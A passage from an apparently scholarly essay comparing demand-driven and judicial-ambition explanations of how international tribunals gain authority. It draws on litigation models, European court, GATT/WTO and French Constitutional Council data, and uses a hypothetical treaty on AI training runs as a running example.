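Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in the same journal that year. In 1997 they had published a checklist of the features of effective courts, based on the two European ones, which Posner and Yoo treated as a leading statement of the opposing view. Helfer and Slaughter criticised Posner and Yoo's theory, methods and data, and proposed a theory of "constrained independence", in which states create independent tribunals because independence makes the states' promises believable. If Belmont could dismiss any judge who ruled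 against it, Arden would have little reason to rely on Belmont's promises. The states then use subtler controls to keep the judges from overreaching, including the tribunal's design, political pressure and criticism of its reasoning.

On the scale in the example, Posner and Yoo fear that a judge who no longer depends on governments will rule 8. Helfer and Slaughter still expect her to notice the limit at 6, because governments have other ways to respond. Both sides accept that pressure from states restrains judges, but they disagree about whether that pressure must include control over appointments.

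Posner and Yoo's data measure how well tribunals perform, not how far their rulings reach, so they do not settle this. States may also choose dependent arbitrators mostly for disputes they are already willing to settle, which would make dependent tribunals look effective whatever their members did. A weakness of Helfer and Slaughter's theory is that it lists so many subtle controls that it is easy to find one to explain any case of restraint.

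In Alter and Helfer's summary, Tom Ginsburg (2005) predicts that judges will make more law when an agreement has more parties, and when the agreement is harder to amend or the judges are harder to overrule. They will make less when states can easily leave. If a single state can block an override, a ruling is safer among ten states than between two, because there is a better chance that at least one of them will like it. A state that can easily leave can go without the others' agreement, so a judge who wants to keep it in the system has to consider what it will tolerate.

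Europe does not fit Ginsburg's prediction about numbers well. Weiler dated the court's most expansive lawmaking to the period from 1962 to the mid-1970s, when the Community was smallest. It had six members until 1973, nine after that, and ten from 1981. This does not refute Ginsburg, since a court can declare its founding doctrines only once, and the unanimity rule made overrides difficult even among six states. But it suggests that we can infer little from the number of parties unless we also know what each of them wants.

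### Can any ruling count against the theory?

Critics of the ambition account object that "judges want power" fits any ruling, because a bold ruling counts as seizing power and a cautious one as protecting it. *Costa v. Enel* can serve as evidence of both, since the court announced a far-reaching principle and then avoided a confrontation with Italy. An account that fits every possible ruling cannot explain why authority grew in one place and not in another.

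The objection is fair to the bare claim that judges seek power. It is weaker against the strategic version, which predicts when a judge will be bold and when she will be cautious. In the table, only the judge who cares about survival changes her ruling as the governments' limit changes. A researcher can therefore identify when threats became stronger or weaker and check whether the rulings changed with them.

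European lawmaking offers a way to test whether fear of being overridden restrains a court. Until the late 1980s, every government had to agree to change the Community's legislation. From 1989, a qualified majority (a weighted vote short of unanimity) could change some of it, but treaty amendments still needed unanimous agreement. A strategic court should therefore have become more careful in rulings based on legislation that a majority could now rewrite, but not in rulings based on the treaties. If it became equally cautious in both, or bolder in both, fear of an override would be a poor explanation for the change. Statistical tests of judicial restraint use similar reasoning.

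Career motives can be tested separately. Judges on the Andean court, the South American court with the same basic design as the European one, can serve a second term but not a third. If they are cautious because they want to be reappointed, they should become bolder in their second term. If they stay as cautious, something else is restraining them, perhaps concern for the court's standing or a sincere view of what the law requires.

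Such tests are hard to carry out. Overrides, for example, could be rare for two opposite reasons. Governments may be unable to act against the court, or the court may anticipate their reactions so well that they rarely need to. Judges also have to guess how much governments will tolerate, so when governments do override a ruling, a defender of the strategic version can say that the judges guessed wrong. To rule out that excuse, a researcher needs evidence of what governments would have tolerated that is independent of the rulings, such as the positions governments took before the court decided.

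## Models of law shaped by litigants before indifferent judges

Since it is so hard to infer a judge's aims from her rulings, another approach is to assume she has none and see how far the law moves anyway. Several American economists and lawyers began doing this in 1977 to explain the common law, the body of rules that judges build up by deciding private lawsuits. Richard Posner had claimed that these rules are mostly *efficient*, meaning that they keep the total cost to everybody as low as possible, and he credited judges for this. In the new models, the efficiency comes from litigants instead, which is why Zywicki, a legal scholar, describes the models as stressing the "demand" side of lawmaking. Because their judges have no aims, these models are the nearest existing mathematics for a disinterested enforcer.

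### Which rules people challenge

The economist Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that a rule's survival depends on how often people attack it in court, which depends on whether they have a lasting stake in disputes of that kind. In an invented example, a tanker company and a fishing fleet share a strait, and their ships sometimes collide. The law leaves the fleet to bear its own losses, although the company could prevent collisions more cheaply. Over the coming years, this rule will cost the fleet $80 million and the company $20 million. If the company were liable, the fleet's costs would fall to $10 million and the company's would rise to $50 million, so the total would drop from $100 million to $60 million.

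After the next collision, the fleet has one chance in four of getting the rule overturned, and a trial would cost each side $3 million. (The damages for the collision cancel out, since one side gains what the other loses.) Overturning the rule would save the fleet $70 million, so its expected gain from a trial is $17.5 million, or $14.5 million after legal costs. The company expects to lose $7.5 million at trial plus $3 million in legal costs, so it will pay at most $10.5 million to settle. The fleet won't accept less than $14.5 million, so the case goes to court.

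Once the fleet has won, the company now has the reason to challenge the rule. At the same odds, a trial is worth $4.5 million to the company and would cost the fleet $20.5 million, so the fleet pays the company to drop the case. The cheaper rule survives because challenges to it settle before trial, even though the judge would overturn either rule one time in four.

The outcome changes if one or both sides have no stake in future disputes. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, explains that if neither side expects to be in such a dispute again, neither has a reason to fight over the rule, and the law stays as it is. If only one side expects to be, precedents come to favour that side, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. Suppose the company's ships collide with holidaymakers who each cross the strait once. No holidaymaker will pay for a trial to protect the next one, but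 the company can spend heavily, litigate repeatedly or wait for a case with convenient facts.

The legal scholar George Priest, also in 1977, reached a conclusion like Rubin's without assuming that anybody cares about future cases. *Adjudication as a Private Good* (Landes and Posner, 1978) sets out his reasoning. Inefficient rules lead to more accidents and worse ones, so the parties have more money at stake. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the defendant thinks she has a 40 per cent chance, and a trial would cost them $30,000 between them. If the damages are $100,000, she expects to win $60,000 and he expects to lose $40,000. The $20,000 gap is less than the cost of a trial, so they save money by settling. If the damages are $200,000, the gap is $40,000, and they go to trial. Judges therefore see inefficient rules more often and have more chances to replace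 them, even if they don't know which rules are inefficient.

### Parties who come back

Three years earlier, the law professor Marc Galanter had described, without equations, how a lasting stake affects precedent. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter 1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", such as a divorcing spouse or somebody injured in a car accident, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company or a tax authority. Repeat players know the procedures and the court staff, and they can accept losing some cases. They can also "play for rules" by settling cases that look likely to produce a bad precedent and fighting those that look likely to produce a good one. One-shotters will usually take money over the chance of a good precedent. Precedents therefore come to favour repeat players even when the judge is impartial.

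Galanter cites Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers over a statute requiring good faith. A dealer who had lost his franchise might have a lot of money at stake. The manufacturers risked little in any single case, but they wanted an interpretation that would guide their staff in future, and they could afford to keep litigating until they got one.

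The repeat player can also be an enforcement agency. Landes and Posner suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, might do best to bring cases against small firms that care little about precedent. It could then build favourable law even if the judges did not want to enlarge its powers.

Whether repeat play explains who wins is less certain. Lempert objected in *A Classic at 25* (1999) that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, from the same symposium, cites a large body of research in which repeat players do better. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals. Organisations also tend to be richer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of money.

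### Why anyone would pay for a precedent

Landes and Posner doubted that private parties would produce enough precedent. A clear ruling helps everybody who later faces the same question, but the two parties pay for it. If they do not expect another such dispute, they receive none of that benefit. Associations and campaign groups can partly make up for the shortfall by bringing test cases or submitting arguments in other people's cases.

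Judges who depend on fees have little reason to set precedents either. A private judge who explains her decision gives free guidance to her competitors, and a clear rule leaves people with fewer disputes. If both sides must consent to her hearing the case, a precise rule also drives away whichever side it disfavours. Landes and Posner expected such judges to prefer vague standards that leave each side with a "fighting chance". They conceded that a judge might publish reasons to advertise her competence, but thought this "no more than plausible". The investment tribunals that built up precedent without a permanent court may have done this, although they also had a duty to give reasons.

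Judges who are paid by the case and control precedent have a different temptation, which is to attract more lawsuits by writing confusing opinions or creating new rights. English judges received part of their pay from litigants' fees until 1825. The operator of an AI enforcer would have the same temptation if it charged for each complaint, even if the system itself had no interest in money.

Landes and Posner also thought that Rubin and Priest misunderstood how precedent works. In Rubin's model, as they describe it, one successful challenge replaces an inefficient rule, but a failed challenge does not strengthen it. Priest's judges choose efficient rules at a constant rate, whatever earlier courts decided. Landes and Posner assumed instead that each ruling adds a little weight to one side. An inefficient rule that most precedents already support will then survive most challenges, and each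 failed challenge will strengthen it. In their worked example of Priest's case, the average efficiency of the law falls from 0.50 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When both parties had an equal and lasting stake, the law improved again, as in Rubin's model. So even when judges are indifferent, we cannot predict how litigation will change the law unless we know who has a stake in it and how much weight one ruling carries.

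### A steady mix of narrow and broad rules

Cooter and Kornhauser (1980), in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, modeled legal change as a Markov process, in which the chance that a rule changes depends only on the present rule. They assumed that judges have no preference between rules. Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, reports that in their model litigation raises the share of efficient rules but, except under special conditions, never eliminates the inefficient ones. Judges who ignore efficiency will sometimes overturn an efficient rule, so the law settles into a steady mix in which as many rules become inefficient as become efficient.

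Miceli simplified the model to two rules, so it is easy to apply to the treaty between Arden and Belmont. The rates in this illustration are invented. The rule on training runs is either *narrow*, so that each job counts separately, or *broad*, so that jobs continuing from the same saved parameters count together. In any year, somebody challenges a narrow rule with probability *a* and a broad one with probability *b*. An indifferent enforcer reverses either rule with the same probability, say one half.

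Suppose 100 pairs of states have this treaty, all starting with the narrow rule, and *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1. In the first year there are 30 challenges, and 15 treaties become broad. In the second year about 13 more become broad and one becomes narrow again, leaving 27 broad treaties. That number rises more and more slowly towards 75, where it stays because 15 per cent of the 25 narrow treaties and 5 per cent of the 75 broad ones change each year, which is 3.75 in each direction.

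In general, the long-run share of time that a treaty spends broad is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With the rates above it is 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. If *a* and *b* are equal, it is 50 per cent. The enforcer's probability of reversal cancels out, because it affects both directions equally.

The total number of disputes cancels out too. If states challenge both rules equally often, the share is 50 per cent whether they file every year or once in twenty years. This qualifies Stone Sweet's idea that a growing flow of disputes builds authority. In the model, a larger flow produces more rulings, but it extends the enforcer's reach only if those who want broader rules file more often than those who want narrower ones. If nobody ever challenges the broad rule, every treaty ends up broad, even though the enforcer in effect decides by tossing a coin.

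Precedent slows the shift toward broad treaties but does not change the share that are broad in the long run. Suppose the enforcer follows the existing rule in four cases out of five and tosses its coin in the other. After ten years, about 25 of the 100 treaties are broad, compared with 67 if it ignored precedent, but the number still approaches 75. Miceli proves that this holds for any strength of precedent short of completely binding. His result assumes that precedent protects both rules equally. It would not hold if precedents accumulated in the way Landes and Posner describe.

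### The same result from a judge who leans

Now suppose the enforcer favors one rule. It switches to the broad rule with probability *u* when somebody challenges the narrow one, and to the narrow rule with probability *d* when somebody challenges the broad one. In the long run, switches in the two directions balance, so the broad rule is in force for a share *au*/(*au* + *bd*) of the time.

Suppose Arden and Belmont challenge the two rules equally often, at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the enforcer leans three to one towards the broad rule, so that *u* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.25. The long-run share is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75 per cent. The share was the same when the enforcer was indifferent and there was a threefold imbalance in demand.

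Knowing every date on which the rule changed would not help us tell the two enforcers apart, because under both a narrow treaty has a 15 per cent chance of becoming broad each year and a broad one has a 5 per cent chance of becoming narrow. The difference is in the challenges that fail. The table shows what we would expect over 400 treaty-years, such as 100 treaties observed for four years each, once the shares of narrow and broad treaties are stable.

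| | Threefold demand, indifferent enforcer | Equal demand, leaning enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Years under the narrow rule | 100 | 100 |
| Challenges to it | 30 | 20 |
| Successful challenges to it | 15 | 15 |
| Years under the broad rule | 300 | 300 |
| Challenges to it | 30 | 60 |
| Successful challenges to it | 15 | 15 |

A researcher therefore cannot distinguish the demand account from the ambition account by outcomes alone. She needs filing rates, the number of challenges to each rule divided by the time it was in force. Raw totals would mislead her about demand. In the first column, the states filed 30 challenges against each rule, but the broad rule was in force three times as long, so they challenged it at a third of the rate.

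Miceli's historical example has this problem. Early in the nineteenth century, American law generally made people pay for accidents they caused to strangers, even if they had been careful. By mid-century they usually had to pay only if they had been negligent. Miceli accepts the historian Morton Horwitz's view that judges made the change to help young industries, especially the railways. That motive is gone, so Miceli attributes the negligence rule's survival to litigation. He argues that people challenge the rule less often because it costs society less, since victims who cannot count on compensation also take care. He may be right, but his evidence is that the rule survived, and he gives no filing rates. Judges who had come to prefer negligence for some other reason would also have kept it.

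American government litigation raises the same difficulty. Galanter cites figures from the political scientist Robert Scigliano showing that the government appealed to the Supreme Court in about one in ten of the cases it lost in the lower courts and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of its appeals, slightly more than the two-thirds or so that appellants won in general. When somebody else appealed, it did unusually well, winning 56 per cent of those cases in 1964–66. Scigliano credited two advantages of a repeat player, the skill of the government's lawyers and the trust they had built up with the court, but also the government's agreement with the court on doctrine, which reflects the judges' own leanings.

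### What a lean does and does not reveal

An enforcer can lean without being ambitious, because *u* and *d* reflect everything that makes one side more likely to win, such as better lawyers, a larger budget or the wording of the treaty. An enforcer that sincerely follows the text will seldom be exactly neutral, because the text will usually support one reading better than the other. If the better reading is the broad one, *u* will be higher than *d* even if the enforcer has no ambition. We can learn from filing rates that an enforcer is leaning, but we need other evidence to find out why.

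An even split between successful and failed challenges does not prove that judges are indifferent either. Suppose half the judges always choose the broad rule, the other half always choose the narrow one, and each challenge goes to a judge at random. On average, half the challenges succeed, as they would if the enforcer tossed a coin. Detecting the judges' views would require looking at each judge's decisions separately.

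Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) study judges with such biases. In their model, an appeal court is more likely to overrule a precedent the further it is from the court's preferred rule, which they say matches the evidence from American courts. They find that the law may never converge, and may swing between extremes when judges are polarised. A treaty that is read broadly 75 per cent of the time might therefore have kept the same meaning for decades, or changed meaning with every new bench.

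An enforcer that leans the other way can cancel out the effect of demand. If Arden's side files three times as often but the enforcer leans three to one towards the narrow rule, the treaty is broad only half the time. Miceli (2009) concludes more generally in *Legal Change* that when judges are biased, the direction of the law depends on whether their bias is strong enough to overcome the effect of selective litigation.

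In the models so far, filing rates have not depended on how judges lean, but in practice people file where they expect to win. Depoorter and Rubin's *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* describes a 2003 model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi in which plaintiffs take borderline claims to sympathetic judges and avoid hostile ones. Sympathetic judges then get more chances to make new law, and their rulings become the standard for everyone else. In the model, the law shifts towards plaintiffs even if both sides have the same stake in future cases.

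This makes a small lean more powerful. If states challenge each rule in proportion to their chance of success, a lean of about 1.7 to one is enough to keep the treaty broad 75 per cent of the time. The enforcer's lean will also produce an imbalance of 1.7 to one in the filing rates, which a researcher could mistake for independent demand. She therefore needs the filing rates, but they are not always enough. She would also want to see demand change for a reason unconnected with the enforcer, such as a new training method that suddenly made it useful to split jobs.

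### Settlement, changing circumstances and authority

Settlement distorts the figures further. The enforcer never rules on complaints that the states settle, so a record of its rulings understates how often states challenged each rule. The missing cases are also a biased sample, because repeat players settle the cases likely to set precedents that would hurt them.

Settlement can also hide a lean towards one side. Depoorter and Rubin summarise a model that Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984, in which parties settle the disputes whose outcome they can predict and take only the uncertain ones to judgment. Plaintiffs then win about half the time, even if the law favours one side. If Belmont knows that the enforcer leans towards Arden, it will settle the hopeless cases, and the enforcer's record will look more balanced than the enforcer is.

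The long-run shares will also be reached only if filing rates and leans stay constant for long enough. In the illustration with strong precedent, the treaties take about 17 years to move halfway to their final mix. Laboratories will probably have changed how they train models by then. Rubin thought something similar happened to American law, with both legislation and case law becoming less efficient in the twentieth century because interest groups had found it cheaper to organise. If so, the law at any one time may reflect filing rates from decades earlier.

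A more basic limit is that most of these models were built to explain efficiency, not the authority of whoever decides the cases. The efficient rule can be a narrow one that leaves the enforcer with less to supervise. For example, if counting jobs together would burden laboratories without making anybody safer, the process that Rubin and Priest describe would favour the narrow rule. The parties can also agree to avoid a rule that burdens them both too much. Landes and Posner observe that an inefficient rule then survives only if it costs less than contracting around it, which for two states means negotiating an override.

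Authority also cannot build up in the two-rule model, since the treaty only moves between two readings. It could build up if each successful challenge by Arden added one obligation and each successful challenge by Belmont removed one. If the enforcer decided by coin toss, the threefold imbalance in demand would then add about one obligation to the treaty every ten years, without limit. This assumes that Belmont files no more often under twenty obligations than under one. In reality Belmont would probably challenge more obligations as they accumulated, and the growth would stop once it won as many challenges per year as Arden.

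## Counts of cases, rulings and government pressure

The published counts for real courts are cruder than filing rates for each rule. They cover the number of cases, the length of rulings, who won, and what governments asked the judges to do. They can still help test both accounts. If demand drives authority, caseloads should grow as people deal with one another more. If judges are strategic, they should give way when enough governments object.

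### Trade and references to the European court

National courts in Europe differ widely in how often they ask the European court for a preliminary ruling. On one count, German courts averaged about 36 requests a year and Portuguese courts about one. In *Constructing a Supranational Constitution*, Stone Sweet and Brunell (1998) attributed the growth of European law mainly to cross-border activity and to European institutions' efforts to make that activity cheaper. They argued that governments "react to but do not control" this behaviour. If they are right, courts in countries that trade more with their neighbours should make more requests.

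*The European Court and the National Courts*, a companion paper by Stone Sweet and Brunell, coded nearly 3,000 references made between 1961 and 1995 by date, country, referring court and subject. Its first test compared eleven countries, counting Belgium and Luxembourg as one. A country's average yearly trade with other members accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in its average yearly references. Each additional 100 billion ecu of trade (the ecu was the unit of account before the euro) was associated with about 22 more references a year, assuming that the paper measured trade in millions, as the size of its numbers implies. The size of a country's economy accounted for 63 per cent of the variation, while its population and public support for the court accounted for almost none.

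The second test followed the whole Community from 1961 to 1992. The best-fitting equation was

references per year = 3.56 + 0.0000938 × trade + 39.93 × (0 up to 1969, 1 from 1970)

For 500 billion ecu of trade, the equation gives about 50 references a year without the last term and about 90 with it. It accounts for 91 per cent of the year-to-year variation.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because any two quantities that both rise over time will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Stone Sweet and Brunell acknowledged this problem, but their equation's errors are almost unrelated from one year to the next, which would be unusual if the match were only a coincidence of two rising quantities. They also ran a harder test, treating each country in each year as a separate observation, 246 in all. Each additional 100 billion ecu of trade still went with about ten more references,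 and the equation accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Carrubba and Lacey tested the argument again in 2005 and, according to Stone Sweet, strongly supported it, although they found that public opinion had some effect too.

The evidence that trade raises the European court's caseload is therefore good. But the jump of 40 references a year from 1970 is the most interesting number for the dispute between the two accounts. By then the court had announced its own doctrines on private rights and the supremacy of European law, and the deadline that governments had set in the treaty for abolishing national restrictions on trade had passed at the end of 1969. The equation uses a single term for both changes, so it cannot divide the 40 references between them. If the doctrines account for most of the jump, the court produced a large part of its own caseload.

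A third equation added the number of European directives and regulations adopted each year. The effect of trade then fell by about a fifth, to 0.0000731, and the jump fell to 31 references. The fit barely improved, so new legislation may account for some of what looked like the effect of trade or of the 1970 change.

None of these equations measures what governments wanted, so the claim that governments do not control the process rests on other evidence, including Stone Sweet and Brunell's studies of free trade in goods and equality between the sexes. The equations also measure only caseload, and a large number of references could have produced only cautious rulings. In his 2005 summary of the project, Stone Sweet accepts that the theory cannot explain many individual judicial decisions without detailed case studies.

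### Complaints in the world trade regime

The world trade regime is a useful comparison because its adjudicators had far less formal power. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect in 1948, and diplomats kept lawyers out of it. Both states had to agree before a panel of three to five people, usually diplomats, could hear their dispute. A defendant could refuse to take part, reject the proposed panellists or stop the panel from reporting its ruling. Stone Sweet took the following figures from the trade lawyer Robert Hudec. The trade figures are totals, in billions of dollars, for trade among Canada, the European Community, Japan and the United States in the last year of each period.

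| Period | Trade | Complaints | Conceded or withdrawn | Panel rulings | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 15 | 53 | 32 | 21 | 15 |
| 1960–69 | 44 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1970–79 | 234 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| 1980–89 | 592 | 115 | 68 | 47 | 40 |

The last two rows fit the demand account well. Complaints grew as trade grew, and in the 1980s more than 80 per cent of disputes were between two of the four big traders. But trade also almost tripled in the 1960s, when complaints nearly stopped, so more trade evidently does not produce litigation by itself.

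In Stone Sweet's account, states began using the panels to make trade policy only in 1970. By then tariffs were low and governments were protecting their industries in other ways, such as subsidies, licences and production standards, which the treaty covered only vaguely. Changing the treaty's important provisions required unanimity. Negotiations over farm trade had also failed, and in the 1980s 44 per cent of complaints concerned agriculture. In 1970 the Nixon administration handed American complaints to trade lawyers. They filed detailed briefs, the panels gave detailed answers, and the lawyers used those answers to plan their next cases. The European Community and Japan disliked this approach but adopted it after the United States and Canada had filed a large number of complaints against them.

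The body of rulings grew faster than the caseload. The average ruling was seven pages long up to 1969, 15 pages in the 1970s and 48 pages after 1985. The panels' reach grew too. One panel found that Japan's taxes on alcoholic drinks discriminated against imports, then described in detail what a lawful tax system would look like. Japan adopted a similar one. In the 1980s the losing state complied, or promised to, in 26 of 35 cases. All nine refusals came from the United States, the European Community or Canada, and the Community's three disputes ended in later negotiations.

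Complainants won 77 per cent of all rulings and 85 per cent of those in the 1980s. The complaining governments may have won so often because they took only their strongest cases to a ruling, rather than because the panels favoured them. They withdrew 40 complaints in the 1980s alone. But in Priest and Klein's model, parties settle predictable cases and complainants should win only about half of the rest, so something must have kept defendants in cases they were likely to lose.

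A dispute over oilseeds suggests one reason. In 1988 the United States challenged the Community's payments to firms that processed oilseeds, and a panel ruled against the Community. France, which had protected the scheme from reform, tried to suppress the ruling, but the Community accepted it and replaced the scheme. In Stone Sweet's reading, the Community used the case to get rid of an expensive programme that it could not change through its own procedures. A government that can blame an outsider for an unpopular change may be willing to lose, and a ruling it wanted is then recorded in the statistics as a defeat.

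The panels also did things that no complainant needed. By the end of the 1980s, their case law allowed them to answer questions the complainant had not raised, if the answers mattered to other disputes, and to issue a ruling after the parties had settled, in order to clarify the law. Demand for dispute resolution cannot explain a ruling issued after a settlement. Such a ruling might still meet a wider demand for guidance from other states, and Stone Sweet would count that as demand too. Institutional ambition is a less natural explanation here than it would be for a permanent court, because each panel dissolved after its case, though a permanent legal office supported the panels from 1981.

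### A forecast for the World Trade Organization

In 1993 the member states agreed to replace this system with compulsory adjudication in the World Trade Organization. A complaint would automatically lead to a panel, neither party could veto any stage, and seven legal experts would hear appeals.

Stone Sweet forecast steadily rising litigation and a powerful authority over trade. That authority did not last after the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. From December 2019, a state that lost before a panel could appeal to a body that could not hear the case. Even a large number of new complaints after that date would not show that the forecast was right, because complaints no longer led reliably to rulings that the loser had to accept. Governments can file for other reasons, such as to gain leverage in negotiations or to satisfy an industry at home.

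The collapse in GATT complaints during the 1960s was already a warning. Stone Sweet wrote that states could have stopped using the panels or abolished judicial power altogether, but had not because they valued the panels and could not agree on an alternative. Under the old system, a defendant could block a single case. The new system allowed one state to leave the whole appeal court without judges, so disabling the court did not require agreement on an alternative.

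A defender of the demand account can reply that the Appellate Body did accumulate authority first, and that the American complaints about its use of precedent confirm this. On this view, Stone Sweet correctly explained how authority grows but misjudged how long the parties will tolerate it. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that litigation will keep rising.

### Which came first in France

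The French Constitutional Council lets us look at the order of events. The 1958 constitution created the Council to stop parliament from encroaching on the executive's powers. Its nine members did not have to be lawyers. Only the president, the prime minister and the heads of the two parliamentary chambers could refer a law to it, and only after parliament passed the law and before it took effect. The drafters considered giving the Council a bill of rights to enforce but decided against it.

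For its first twelve years the Council behaved as its designers had hoped, siding with the prime minister in all six decisions it gave up to 1970. In 1971 the head of the Senate referred a government-sponsored law to the Council, while law professors and the press encouraged it to act. The Council struck down a government's law for the first time. It relied on a text about rights, and so in effect added a bill of rights to the constitution. The drafters had rejected adding one, so the ruling fits Alter and Helfer's definition of expansionist lawmaking.

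Three years later, in 1974, politicians amended the constitution to let any 60 deputies or senators refer a law to the Council, which gave the opposition access to it. Stone Sweet's table shows what happened next.

| Period | Referrals | Decisions | Decisions per year | Decisions against the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 9 | 9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 1974–80 | 66 | 46 | 6.6 | 14 |
| 1981–87 | 136 | 92 | 13.1 | 49 |
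| 1988–93 | 98 | 70 | 11.7 | 38 |

(There are more referrals than decisions from 1974 because several groups could refer the same law.)

The Council had received only a handful of referrals in thirteen years when it gave itself a bill of rights, and the large increase in cases came later. This counts against any version of the demand account in which authority grows gradually as cases accumulate. It doesn't show that the Council could have acted without any demand, because the ruling depended on one referral from the Senate.

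But the ruling could not have produced the later caseload alone. Without wider access, the new rights would have depended on four officials who had sent nine referrals in fifteen years. The wider access would also have mattered less without the ruling, since the opposition could have complained about little except legislative procedure. In practice, most referrals after 1974 were about rights. The growth therefore depended on both the judges' ruling and the politicians' decision to widen access, and we can't measure which contributed more from a single country's history.

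Politicians did not want the Council to become powerful. Left and right both threatened to abolish it when they were in government, but both used it freely in opposition. It was the only institution through which an opposition could change a law without the majority's consent. Opposition parties have referred every annual budget to it since 1974, and from 1981 they referred nearly every major law. This is good evidence for Stone Sweet's claim that litigants, while trying to win the dispute in front of them, build an authority they neither want nor control.

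The table also shows why annulment rates can mislead as a measure of judicial boldness. The Council ruled against the text in seven of its nine decisions before 1974 (78 per cent), but until 1971 it was protecting the executive from parliament. The rate was only 30 per cent in 1974–80, although the Council had become a much greater threat to the government. It rose to 53 per cent in 1981–87.

Politics is one explanation for that later rise. When the left came to power in 1981, it faced a Council whose members had all taken office under the right and served nine-year terms. In 1982 the Council blocked the left's plan to nationalise companies until the government offered shareholders better compensation, which raised the cost by a quarter. But it also blocked the right's deregulation of the press and broadcasting in 1986, and removed much of the right's immigration law in 1993. The members'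 politics may have influenced particular decisions, but the Council constrained both sides.

### Demand that courts create

The French Council's rulings on rights gave opposition parties new reasons to refer laws. Its decisions grew from an average of seven numbered paragraphs in 1974–79 to 23 in 1980–86, as they answered the referrals point by point. The referrals in turn became longer and more sophisticated. A court can thus attract more cases by showing people which arguments will work.

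GATT panels similarly made states meet a higher standard before claiming an exception to free trade. Stone Sweet notes that this widened the grounds for future complaints. In 1976, the European court ruled in *Defrenne II* that women could rely on the treaty's promise of equal pay in national courts, and a steady stream of cases followed. The political scientist Rachel Cichowski found that the ruling also helped a European women's movement develop, which then supported workers and trade unions in bringing new cases. Stone Sweet suggests that the European court builds consistent lines of precedent partly to help lawyers "build litigation markets".

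An enforcer can prompt new complaints without trying to. Suppose the enforcer in the treaty between Arden and Belmont rules that Belmont's three training jobs count as one. To explain the limits of its decision, it adds that combining two separately trained models would raise a different question. Arden's lawyers read this and file a complaint about a combined model the following year. A researcher counting complaints would record two instances of demand, although the second might never have arisen if the enforcer had left that sentence out. An enforcer that wanted more power might have added the same sentence deliberately.

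Demand and ambition are therefore not independent causes, so we cannot simply add up their contributions. The regressions on trade compare each year's trade with the same year's references and do not examine how rulings affected later filings. A better test would follow one area of law at a time and check whether filings rose before or after an expansive ruling. Even then, a rise after the ruling would show only that the court had attracted the cases. Showing that the judges meant to attract them would require other evidence, such as what they wrote to one another.

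### Governments' briefs and the European court

Evidence about the European court's aims is harder to find because the court does not publish its judges' votes. Stone Sweet's 2010 review found no significant research that directly examined the judges' attitudes and preferences, and no serious work on how governments appointed them. Researchers have instead studied whether the court does what governments ask.

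When a national court refers a question to the European court, any member state and the European Commission may file a brief, called an observation, saying how the court should answer. In 1981, the lawyer Eric Stein used these briefs to study the cases in which the court established its main constitutional principles. No government had filed a brief in support of any of those rulings, and every government had opposed at least one. This is evidence against the view that the court was carrying out the governments' wishes.

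Stone Sweet later used the same method to test a theory proposed by the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett. Garrett had argued in 1992 that the court's rulings generally suit powerful states, especially France and Germany, because those states could otherwise punish it. In free trade in goods, the field Garrett had in mind, larger states faced more cases than smaller ones and lost more often, and Germany lost more consistently than almost any other state. Governments' briefs had little effect, whereas the court agreed with the Commission's briefs 90 per cent of the time.

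This is strong evidence against Garrett's version of government control, but weaker evidence about what the judges wanted. A court that opens markets will rule against large countries more often, because exporters most want to sell there. The Commission's success could mean that the court follows the Commission, that both want more integration, that the Commission's lawyers predict the court well, or that the Commission was usually right about the law.

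Cichowski studied references on social policy and the environment that led to rulings between 1976 and 2003. She treated a case as more sensitive if more governments wrote to defend the national practice. If judges fear a backlash, they should defer to governments more often when more of them write. In cases on sex equality and environmental protection they did not, and often they did the opposite.

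A supporter of the strategic theory can reasonably reply that, for roughly the first decade Cichowski studied, the unanimity rule protected the court from an override even if most governments were angry. This reply is weaker for the later years, when a qualified majority could change some legislation.

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla made the most direct claim that the court gives way to governments. They argued in 2008 that it was systematically constrained by the threat that governments would jointly override a ruling and the threat that a single government would refuse to comply. Stone Sweet and Brunell reanalyzed the same data and concluded in 2010 that it refuted both claims. The two teams continued the argument in print in 2012. Stone Sweet's verdict that theories of government control have "failed every serious empirical test" comes from one side of a dispute that is still open, so it does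 not settle whether the threat of override restrains judges.

Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counts as pressure. The lawyer Miguel Poiares Maduro examined every case on national trade restrictions after *Cassis de Dijon*, a 1979 ruling. He found that the court struck down the national rule every time it differed from the rules in most other member states. From the early 1980s the court regularly asked the Commission for information about what the other states did.

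Maduro called this "majoritarian activism". The court overturns a national law despite that government's objections, which makes it look fearless to the losing state. But most other governments already have rules closer to the ones the court prefers, so they have little reason to help the loser reverse the ruling. A court would behave this way whether it was acting strategically or sincerely treating common practice as a guide to what is reasonable. In either case, counting how often individual governments lose would make the court look as if it ignored governments altogether.

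Briefs are also a weak measure of pressure because governments choose when to file them, and presumably do so more often when they think they have a legal argument. A court that agrees with a government may therefore have been persuaded by the argument rather than swayed by pressure. When a court rules against a government, the government may have filed mainly to show voters at home that it had resisted. To measure the effect of pressure alone, a researcher would need to compare cases that were equally strong in law but in which governments took different positions, and no coding scheme can identify such cases very reliably.

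### Disputes that never reached a judge

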